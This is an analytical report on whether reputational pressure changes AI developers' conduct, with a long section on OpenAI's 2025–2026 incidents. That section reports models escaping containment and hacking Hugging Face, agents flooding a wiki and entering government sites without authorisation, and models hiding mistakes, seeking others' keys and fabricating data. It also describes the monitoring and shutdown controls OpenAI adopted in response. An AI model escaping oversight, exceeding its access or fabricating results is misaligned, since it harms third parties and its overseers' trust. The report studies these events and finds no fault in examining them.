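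The Pentagon was much harsher with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits. After the refusal in February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk to national security", a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. *Pathways to AGI* describes a threat to bar any company that works with the government from also working with Anthropic. Such a ban could cost Anthropic far more than one contract, because many large businesses sell to the government. Anthropic promised to fight the designation in court and was still suing in June.

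The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. SiliconANGLE gives the same sum for a one-year contract OpenAI won in June 2025 and describes the later deal as a revision of that contract, so the money may not all have been new.

These decisions reward developers seeking government work for being willing to supply what the customer asks for. A military buyer cares whether it can use a model for its own purposes, and may see limits on surveillance or weapons as a defect. The Pentagon's choices don't show that it would ignore a failure that endangered its own operations, since a chatbot insulting strangers on a social network is a poor test of that.

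### Apple's threat to remove Grok

A person who deletes Grok takes one user from xAI, but Apple can stop all new iPhone users from installing it by removing it from the App Store. In January, Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján urged Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until Musk dealt with the images, according to *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Wyden's office.

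Both apps stayed in the app stores, and Apple said little publicly. Molla reported that users compared this with Apple's 2018 removal of the social network Tumblr over sexualised images of children, and that both stores had since removed a number of smaller apps for generating sexually exploitative pictures. A large developer may be harder to remove. Musk was also already suing Apple, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in its store, and a removal would have given him another argument.

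Apple was nevertheless putting pressure on xAI in private. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026) describes a letter that Apple sent to the senators on 30 January and that NBC News later obtained. The letter sets out what happened:

1. Apple found that both X and Grok broke its rules, and demanded a plan for moderating content.
2. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough".
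3. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps. It decided that X had largely solved its problems but that Grok had not.
4. Apple rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app.
5. xAI made further changes, and Apple approved a later version as substantially improved.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a counterparty made xAI act. Apple set a condition, twice rejected a weak response and got a stronger one. However, this account comes from Apple, which was writing to senators who had criticised it for doing nothing. NBC News also found that people could still get round some of the restrictions by rewording their requests.

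The letter suggests another reason for the limits xAI introduced in January, besides public anger and the British investigation. The Next Web thinks it explains why xAI tried a seemingly inconsistent series of restrictions. Apple's rules can only be part of the explanation, because they don't account for why some limits applied only in countries where the pictures were illegal.

Apple may have wanted to enforce its rules, to satisfy the senators or to protect its own reputation, since it markets its store as a safe place to find apps. If it was protecting its reputation, the pressure on xAI would have been indirect, because the victims and their supporters could embarrass Apple, which had power over xAI. But Apple limited the benefit by keeping its threat secret. Other developers could not learn from it, and users who opened the store in January found Grok near the top of the charts.

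### Which counterparties withdrew

| Counterparty | What it did | How long it lasted | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's users | Joined in January, declined from spring | Visits back to their October 2025 level a year later | Better rivals, with some effect from image limits |
| xAI engineers | Some resigned | Permanent for those who left | Objections to sexual content |
| ChatGPT's users | A small proportion left | Months at most, in total traffic | The Pentagon contract |
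| Businesses | Few adopted Grok | Since before the scandals | Coding quality and existing suppliers |
| The Pentagon | Hired xAI, dropped Anthropic | Anthropic still in court in June | Anthropic's limits on use |
| Apple | Threatened to remove Grok | It never removed the app | Its own rules and political pressure |

ChatGPT users were the only large group of customers that clearly left in protest, and their objection was to a contract. They could easily switch to Claude, whose maker had just publicly refused the same customer. Someone upset by false answers or weak safeguards rarely has such a clear choice, because every chatbot has some of both.

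## What incident databases and company filings show about responses

Bard's and Grok's failures received so much press coverage that Google and xAI could hardly ignore them. Collections of hundreds or thousands of incidents include many lesser-known cases, so they better show what companies usually do after a failure.

### How the databases find incidents

Anyone can submit a news article to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to add it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025 and the 4,743 articles about them. Almost all the articles were in English, and a handful of people had submitted hundreds each. One of them told the researchers that the search for articles on an incident ended when new ones added nothing or time ran out. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of how much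 attention an incident received.

The OECD's monitor gathers cases automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to form a separate event. If a developer announces a repair a month after a failure, the two may never appear under the same event.

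Both methods favour failures that make a good story. Journalists can easily report on a chatbot that insults a customer, because there is a screenshot, but may never cover one that gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice. Their interests also change. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining a larger share of the coverage while others are losing it. The monitor's automatic labels also need some care, since OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* lists reputational harm based on the company's own prospectus.

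Every incident in these databases meets the first of the five conditions, because somebody saw it and wrote about it. Estimates of how often companies respond based on these databases therefore leave out the failures that put companies under no public pressure.

### How often companies respond

In 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors began to tag articles that contained a public response from an AI system's developer or the organisation that deployed it. Richards and colleagues found such tags on only 48 of the 962 incidents. Even that count overstates how often companies volunteered a response, because 97 per cent of the 163 tagged articles did not fit the editors' own definition. Many described the reactions of victims, parents or politicians, and others quoted a company answering a journalist or a regulator. Only five contained an official statement that a company had volunteered.

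Companies certainly respond more often than the database shows, because its editors depend on what people submit. Richards and colleagues also judged that none of the companies that issued official statements had explained what it had learnt or would do differently. That judgement seems too harsh on Google, given its post about Gemini's faults.

Incidents were less likely to have tagged responses when one known organisation had both developed and deployed the system than when the developer and deployer were unknown. The first group made up 45 per cent of all incidents but only 33 per cent of those with tagged responses. The second made up 9 per cent of all incidents and 29 per cent of those with responses. Four in five of these anonymous cases involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated among students, parents organised meetings, the police investigated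 and the state promised a new law. People were very angry but had no developer to punish, so they demanded legislation.

Companies may also respond more seriously to a business than to individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but opened an investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The difference fits the idea that a large counterparty has more power than scattered users, though the comparison covers only two incidents at one company.

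*When AI Fails, What's Next?* covers far more cases. It uses 9,705 entries from three collections, the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, with one news article for each entry. A language model listed every response the article reported, then gave each entry up to five labels. It found no response, or no real AI incident, in 2,803 entries. The table shows how common five kinds of response were among the 6,893 entries the model classified. The ranges are the lowest and highest figures from the three collections.

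| Response | Examples | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Lawsuits, official investigations, fines | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | Analysis of causes, internal review | 30.1–42.8% |
| Correction and restriction | Switching off a feature, pausing a service in one country | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial and market | Compensation, removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
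| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act | 3.3–4.4% |

Counting entries without a response, someone restricted or withdrew a system in only about 14 to 18 per cent of cases. Legal action was recorded much more often, partly because the press can see lawsuits but usually can't see a company retraining a model. The figure for denial is probably also too low, because journalists rarely have anything to report when a company stays silent.

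The financial and market category mostly does not measure reputational penalties. It includes compensation and settlements, which are legal costs, but leaves out customers who leave and investors who sell. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* therefore mentions the $100 billion that Alphabet lost after the Bard error without counting it as a response. Removal from an app store is the closest thing in the table to a reputational penalty.

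The labels are good enough for broad comparisons. In a check of 375 extracted statements, 87 per cent were faithful to the article. Two people independently labelled 300 entries and agreed on about two-thirds of the labels that either of them used. The model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. A difference of a few percentage points between two kinds of response therefore means little. The labels also don't distinguish an announced plan from a finished repair.

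### Developers and the companies that use their models

Most studies of incidents mix companies that develop models with companies that only use them. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the deployer's side and kept 68 in which a chatbot misbehaved and most or all of the conversation was public. They recorded the most serious consequence for the deployer as reputational damage in 87 per cent of cases, legal liability in just over 10 per cent, and financial loss in two cases.

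The 87 per cent figure is less striking because the collection included only failures that had become public, and bad publicity itself counted as evidence of reputational damage. Deployers suffered severe consequences in about a fifth of the reputational cases, or roughly 12 incidents, and often took the system offline. But the researchers counted an incident as severe if it led to withdrawal, urgent changes or negative coverage in major international media, so the link between severe damage and withdrawal is partly a matter of definition.

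Almost all of the 68 incidents drew bad publicity, but in 69 per cent of them the deployers made no known operational change. They patched the system in 19 per cent and shut it down in 12 per cent. Some deployers may have made repairs without announcing them.

The severe cases include chatbots at the delivery company DPD, a Chevrolet dealership and a helpline for people with eating disorders, as well as Microsoft's Tay and Google's AI Overviews. A dealership can remove its chatbot and go on selling cars, whereas Google kept AI Overviews, which were central to its plans for search, so the shutdown rate among deployers probably overstates how readily a frontier developer would withdraw an important product.

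Le Jeune and colleagues traced 76 per cent of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15 per cent to deliberate abuse and 9 per cent to other technical faults. The recorded damage fell on the business whose name was on the chatbot, even when another company had built the model. Richards and colleagues found several responses from large technology companies that had deployed their own language models, but none where another business had deployed the model. They suspect that selling models through other businesses has made developers less accountable. It may also have made their responses less visible, because a developer can apologise to a customer and repair the model privately.

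When a company announces a repair, the public cannot easily tell how much it helps. Le Jeune and colleagues replayed the 68 conversations through ten safety filters to see how many failures each would catch. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged eight, and Microsoft's Azure filters flagged 33. GPT-4o caught 61 when the researchers gave it a list of hazards to look for, but it also flagged about 8 per cent of the corrected, harmless versions. If a company had responded to one of these incidents by installing a standard filter, the filter would often have missed the same failure. The tools have changed since early 2025, and the researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing.

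### Whose risks companies report

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about important risks, including risks from AI, in their filings. *Whose Risks Count?* uses these filings to test whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm they later caused. It covers 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and uses language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

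In half of these incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. In 44.5 per cent, it disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, and in 5 per cent only afterwards. The standard for disclosure was lenient, since even a sentence as vague as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as wrong answers and security holes, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies are legally required to disclose only risks that matter to investors, so the gap does not mean that they broke the law. It does suggest that they expect harm spread across the public to cost them little, which matches what the share-price studies found for third-party harm. The researchers could not observe the costs, so some companies may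 have faced a risk and failed to mention it.

The filings often present AI failures as a danger to the company. For 951 incidents, a company disclosed the relevant risk at some point, and for 365 of those, the company named only itself as a victim. That figure combines reputational harm with liability, fines and lost revenue, so it doesn't show how often companies worry about their reputations. Some clearly do, including Microsoft, which mentioned reputational harm three times in one passage about AI in August 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared.

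Incidents rarely changed the risk warnings in company filings. In November 2024, Gemini told a student to die after the student asked for help with homework. Alphabet's previous annual report already mentioned "harmful content", and its next one added a risk about people's rights over their own image but nothing about threatening messages. Of the 1,901 incidents, only 23 led to a revision that named the technology, product or harm involved, and companies themselves reported only 33.

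The timing also suggests that companies were not learning mainly from their own failures. The researchers identified 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Only 6 per cent came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Of all 972, 94 per cent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share of incidents whose risk type a company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Companies now warn investors about AI much more often, probably because AI is so widely discussed.

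Snap is a partial exception. In August 2023 its chatbot My AI unexpectedly posted a strange image to users, and two months later the company warned in a filing, for the first time, that faulty AI could hurt its reputation and drive users away. In the same filing, Snap mentioned a preliminary enforcement notice from Britain's data-protection regulator, so the image may have had little to do with the warning.

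*Whose Risks Count?* cites research by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already priced in the risk, in which case the shares lost some of their value before the incident. Or investors may forgive a company that warned them.

Other research cited in the study found that publicity had a stronger effect. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. AI companies also narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after the results of an independent audit were published. The audit is probably the better model for reputational discipline, because it named companies and measured a fault that they could fix and others could remeasure.

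The filings cover frontier developers poorly. OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, but the study excludes it, along with Anthropic and X, because they did not file such reports. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk before 44 per cent of its incidents, including 66 per cent of its system failures but none of its harms to society. Among the companies covered, those that supplied the AI system had disclosed the risk before 58 per cent of incidents, compared with 24 per cent for those that only used one. Suppliers, or at least their lawyers, were therefore more aware of the risks.

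### Whether a fix lasted

Few records follow a company long enough to show whether it became more careful. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* relies on the first article linked to each incident, which journalists often write before the company has done much. *Whose Risks Count?* stops at the next regular filing. None of the four studies checked a year later whether the same failure had recurred.

A database entry written soon after an incident can overstate the company's response. After errors were found in articles that the technology website CNET had written with AI, its parent company paused such articles, and in January 2023 CNET told staff that it would stop using AI to generate articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again, so an entry from January would have recorded a much firmer correction than CNET made. An early entry on Google's response to the "gorilla" labels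 in its photo app would have looked just as reassuring.

OpenAI's 2023 dispute with Italy is a rare case in which the records document both a frontier developer's failure and its repair. After a data breach exposed users' conversations and payment details, the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several violations and restored the service that spring, while the investigation continued. The incident did discipline OpenAI, but through a regulator that could close a national market. The records do not show how well the corrections worked in later versions of ChatGPT.

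### Reporting laws and what the public sees

New laws will give officials reports of some incidents that journalists never hear about. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If a threat is imminent, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the bill's summary on CalMatters.

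The public will not normally see these reports. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts them from California's public records act, along with employees' reports and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Officials may pass incident reports on, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Confidential reports can lead to investigations or fines, but they cannot drive customers away.

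California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about incidents, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. If that report describes serious failures, readers will not know which developer was careless, so the damage would fall on the whole industry's reputation. Because there are so few frontier developers, journalists may sometimes guess which one was involved, though they may guess wrong.

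New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A shorter deadline helps officials contain the harm, but it affects a developer's reputation only if the report or its contents become public. The European AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require them to inform the public.

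Secrecy may lead a developer to describe a failure more frankly, because it need not fear a scandal, and could keep the details of a security hole from attackers. But aviation, which inspired the AI Incident Database, makes much of this information public. Specialist teams investigate American air accidents and publish detailed findings, so other companies can learn from them and passengers can find out which airline was involved. A state could keep an AI developer's first report confidential and name the company once the danger had passed.

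## What OpenAI and Anthropic changed under criticism in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's failures in 2025 and 2026 are much better documented than most entries in an incident database. The company published several accounts of what it had changed, and journalists, critics and state lawyers disputed parts of them. But while it was being criticized, OpenAI was also under investigation, getting worrying results from its own tests and planning to sell shares, and any of these could have made it more careful.

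### Five tests for crediting reputation

A change is good evidence of reputational discipline if it passes five tests:

1. It came after publicity about the failure.
2. It cost the company money, time or customers.
3. It addressed the cause of the failure.
4. It lasted after public attention moved on.
5. No legal duty or internal finding explains it better.

Even a change that makes AI much safer can be weak evidence that reputation influenced the developer, for example if a law required the change. The tests also don't detect deterrence, where a developer avoids doing something because it fears bad publicity.

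The last test is the hardest to apply because a company may know about a fault for months and fix it only when the public finds out. In that case, both the discovery and the publicity were necessary for the fix. It therefore helps to know when the company learned of a problem as well as when it acted.

### Flattery and the Raine lawsuit

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had released the update because trials with users went well, even though some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely.

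No law required OpenAI to withdraw the update, and its trial results had supported keeping it, so the pressure came from the public. But the complaints also gave OpenAI new information, so a company that cared only about the quality of its product might have done the same. The withdrawal was also easy, since OpenAI could return to a version it already had.

The improvement may not have lasted, since GPT-5 was again prone to flattery in the August 2025 test that Kirgis and colleagues used for comparison. The model behaved much better by October, but by then OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over a death.

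The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls, which it said it was already working on, and introduced them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to their child's, limit when and how the child uses ChatGPT, and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress.

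The controls address only part of the problem, because they work only if a parent sets them up and do nothing for adults. OpenAI's effort does seem to have continued, since its *Safety* news page lists further protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026, more than a year later.

The effects of reputation and the law are almost impossible to separate here, because the lawsuit created both the publicity and the claim for damages. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, also began an inquiry into chatbots and children that September. OpenAI had already announced the controls by then, so the inquiry cannot have caused the announcement, though it may have sped up the launch.

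### The Hugging Face intrusion and the August pause

OpenAI's most serious incident came in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model escaped from a closed internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them complete the test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their models that summer. In those cases, however, the developers had given the models internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

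OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored this work piece by piece under stricter controls. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

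ABC News reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI "would" pause some training, but OpenAI's post describes the two-week pause in the past tense. If the post is right, OpenAI had accepted at least some of the delay before it could get public credit for it, which makes it less likely that the pause was just for public relations.

OpenAI also spent more on monitoring. It had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left some training runs and tests in which models used tools unmonitored. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

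OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the models it watches. Unlike a two-week pause, the extra computing continues for as long as the monitoring does. The change also addressed the cause directly, because the intrusion had happened during the kind of test that the old system did not always cover.

OpenAI's existing rules are a good rival explanation for part of this. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it then slowed Astra's development, as its own rules required. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during the development of any model that reached the critical threshold, whether or not the company planned to release it.

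These rules explain the slower work on Astra, but not why OpenAI stopped other models immediately after the intrusion. The intrusion itself might explain that, because a developer whose model escapes learns that its containment does not work and has reason to fix it even if no journalist hears about the escape.

The delay to Astra was short. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and set out safeguards for release. The model was available by 11 September, at most five weeks after the slowdown began.

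Fear of a scandal does not seem to have made OpenAI careful before July. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts have said basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the models had improved faster than expected but that the company also lacked sufficient security controls. If the missing controls were basic, OpenAI probably saved little by leaving them out, and the prospect of reputational damage was still not enough to make it adopt them.

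Critics also point to OpenAI's safety staffing. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website that grades OpenAI on its legal commitments, says the company dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Some of their members may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company, so the number of teams is an imperfect measure of its safety effort.

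### The wiki incident and the disclosure framework

In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about this for weeks and said nothing. In early September, after the story came out, the company confirmed the incident, said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework in the coming weeks.

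This is the clearest sign that publicity changed OpenAI's conduct, because the company had apparently known the facts for some time and only the public's knowledge had changed. The evidence is only about disclosure, though, and OpenAI may have fixed whatever allowed the posts while keeping quiet about them.

The silence also shows how reputational pressure can give developers a reason to hide incidents. OpenAI had just been through a worldwide scandal over Hugging Face, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing, and keeping it secret was the easiest way to avoid that.

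OpenAI published the framework as promised on 16 September, eleven days after the confirmation, together with reports on six more incidents. In one, a model in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then fabricated earnings figures when it could not find the real figures.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning that a model did something its developers or users had not intended. Safety and alignment staff then place it on one of three tracks:

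| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with a possible early notice |

The third track is mainly for complex cases that involve third parties. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would presumably fall under it, so the deadlines are weakest for the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. The delay may be justified, because publishing details too early could help attackers, but it also protects OpenAI when the news would hurt it most.

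The new process is still meaningfully faster than what came before. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin found that the earliest incident dated from October 2025. OpenAI may have discovered it much later. Either way, the public learned of it about eleven months after it happened.

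OpenAI warned that the six reports should not be taken as a guide to how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Customers therefore cannot use them to compare OpenAI with its rivals or with itself a year earlier. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction, and thought it could help push other developers to do the same (ABC News, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, 2026).

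Existing law does not explain the framework well. Chen described it as voluntary, because the industry had no common standard. Constantin adds that OpenAI had signed the European code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of posts by AI agents does not fit neatly into either category. The threat of legal action is a better alternative explanation. *Politico* reported on 4 September, the day before Constantin's article, that California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face incident.

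California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026). The claim was still untested in early December, and the two sides may count differently, since one of OpenAI's reports can cover several escapes. If the state is right, OpenAI was still not disclosing most of its incidents after promising openness.

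California's lawsuit against OpenAI could discourage other developers from publishing their failures, because doing so gives state lawyers evidence. But it could also make secrecy riskier, because California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

### A safety researcher on the foundation's board

On 9 September OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, would join the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The announcement came between the wiki confirmation and the disclosure framework, which made it look like a response to the scandals.

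*OpenAI Report Card* gives a less flattering explanation of Christiano's appointment, saying it looked like a public relations move. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised California's attorney general that within a year it would add a foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline and raised the number of such directors from one to two, out of eleven.

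OpenAI appointed somebody because of the agreement, but the agreement did not require it to choose a person who had spent years warning about dangerous AI. Bad publicity may have influenced that choice. But one director out of eleven can do little alone, and the appointment was a small burden on OpenAI compared with a pause in training.

### The second pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. Its monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

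An internal finding therefore explains this pause better than publicity does, although OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Reputation may have contributed indirectly if the July scandal persuaded OpenAI to spend more on monitoring, which would have helped it discover the problem in September.

The new escape shows that the repairs after July had not fully solved the containment problem. But OpenAI did improve: it detected this escape and stopped, whereas *OpenAI Report Card* describes the July escape as undetected.

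On 28 September OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. It later promised to block releases over behavioural problems, and this decision fits that promise. If the promise still affected a major release sixteen months later, that would be good evidence of lasting change. But a model that breaks into computers is much more dangerous than one that flatters people, so OpenAI might have held this one back even in early 2025.

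The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news that OpenAI had shelved the model. If OpenAI had done so mainly to improve its image, it would probably have announced the decision itself. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House the next day, and a company under suspicion had an obvious reason to arrive with evidence of restraint. Pandey reports that Trump announced a voluntary safety agreement among the leading companies at that meeting.

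OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks later. A frontier developer could lose many customers by going seven weeks without a planned flagship model, so the decision passes the cost test more clearly than anything OpenAI did in 2025.

OpenAI was more cautious about committing itself to future delays. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it shelved the model, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training of this kind. Ideally these would be full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which leaves it free to continue training with less thorough documents.

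### The November rules

OpenAI described the changes together in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to EconoTimes, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of their environments. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts staff and pauses the work. Under the August procedure, a pause could take up to an hour because people had to investigate first.

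A system called Control Room can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and stops it automatically if Control Room fails. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI did not claim that escape was impossible, and it acknowledged that its stricter demands for evidence delay releases.

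These rules address the causes of both the July and September escapes. But in early December they were less than three weeks old, and it was too early to tell whether OpenAI would keep them if a rival moved ahead.

The document appeared two days after California sued, asking a court to order safeguards. The lawsuit is very unlikely to have prompted the rules themselves, because OpenAI had already publicly introduced Control Room on 9 November. But the state's investigation had been under way for more than two months and may well have influenced them.

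OpenAI also kept the final decision on disclosure inside the company. In September it said employees who were overruled could appeal to senior leaders. By November such disagreements went to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. The company's top management can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards.

### Bad publicity or other pressures

All the changes came after bad publicity of some kind, so timing alone does not separate them. The other four tests do.

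| Change | Cost | Addressed the cause | Lasted | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update withdrawn | Small | Yes | Flattery returned in GPT-5 | Users' complaints as information |
| Parental controls | Small | In part | Yes | Lawsuit |
| August pause and monitoring | Large | Yes | Monitoring expanded by November | The intrusion itself and Astra's test results |
| Disclosure framework | Moderate | Secrecy only | At least two months | State investigation |
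| Christiano's appointment | Small | Very little | Yes, so far | Agreement with California |
| September pause | Moderate | Yes | Eleven days | Escape found by monitors |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Large | Yes | Seven weeks, then a successor | Internal tests |
| November rules | Large | Yes | Too early to tell | State investigation and earlier escapes |

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a more cautious OpenAI after viral warnings from former researchers, resignations and disclosures about escaping agents. That sequence is consistent with publicity having forced the company to reform. If it did, employees probably mattered more than users. Visits to ChatGPT rose after the Hugging Face incident, but a developer cannot easily replace senior researchers who leave because they no longer trust it.

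OpenAI gives a different account, saying it slowed down because of the intrusion, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its own research. This explanation deserves some scepticism, since a company would be unlikely to admit that it had paused because of bad press. But it explains the two pauses and the shelved model better than bad press would, because each followed a specific technical finding.

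Governments were also putting pressure on OpenAI. Before July, OpenAI (2026) had already published a governance framework to show how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union. In October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents. That demand came too late to explain the August and September changes, but it could have affected the November rules.

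OpenAI's planned share sale complicates the comparison. Investors are counterparties, so if OpenAI became more careful because it feared they would pay less for its shares, that was reputational discipline too. If it only wanted to settle legal disputes before the sale, it was responding to the law, but its conduct would have been much the same.

A shortage of computing power may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause training. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. A company short of capacity can use the chips from a paused training run to serve customers. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this. The most important safeguards, such as monitoring, made the shortage worse.

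OpenAI's leaders also wanted rivals to slow down. In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would need common standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". In September, he discussed a joint pause at a staff meeting. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that the company asked California's governor for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The earlier economic example predicts such requests. It also suggests that one company is unlikely to pause for long on its own, and OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total.

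The case that reputational concerns changed the company's behavior is strongest for the disclosure framework and the withdrawal of the flattering update, neither of which required OpenAI to delay a major model. Technical findings or legal pressure better explain the most expensive changes. OpenAI might have responded to the findings much more weakly without public scrutiny, but the public record cannot show whether it would have.

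### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had a much better reputation for safety than OpenAI, partly because its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up with their dangers. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful rivals continued.

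This is the same race problem that makes reputational penalties too weak in the economic example. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would keep going when it paused, and its leaders later called for the industry to slow down together. But a promise to pause only when everyone else does is easy to keep, and customers can no longer learn much from it about how Anthropic differs from its rivals.

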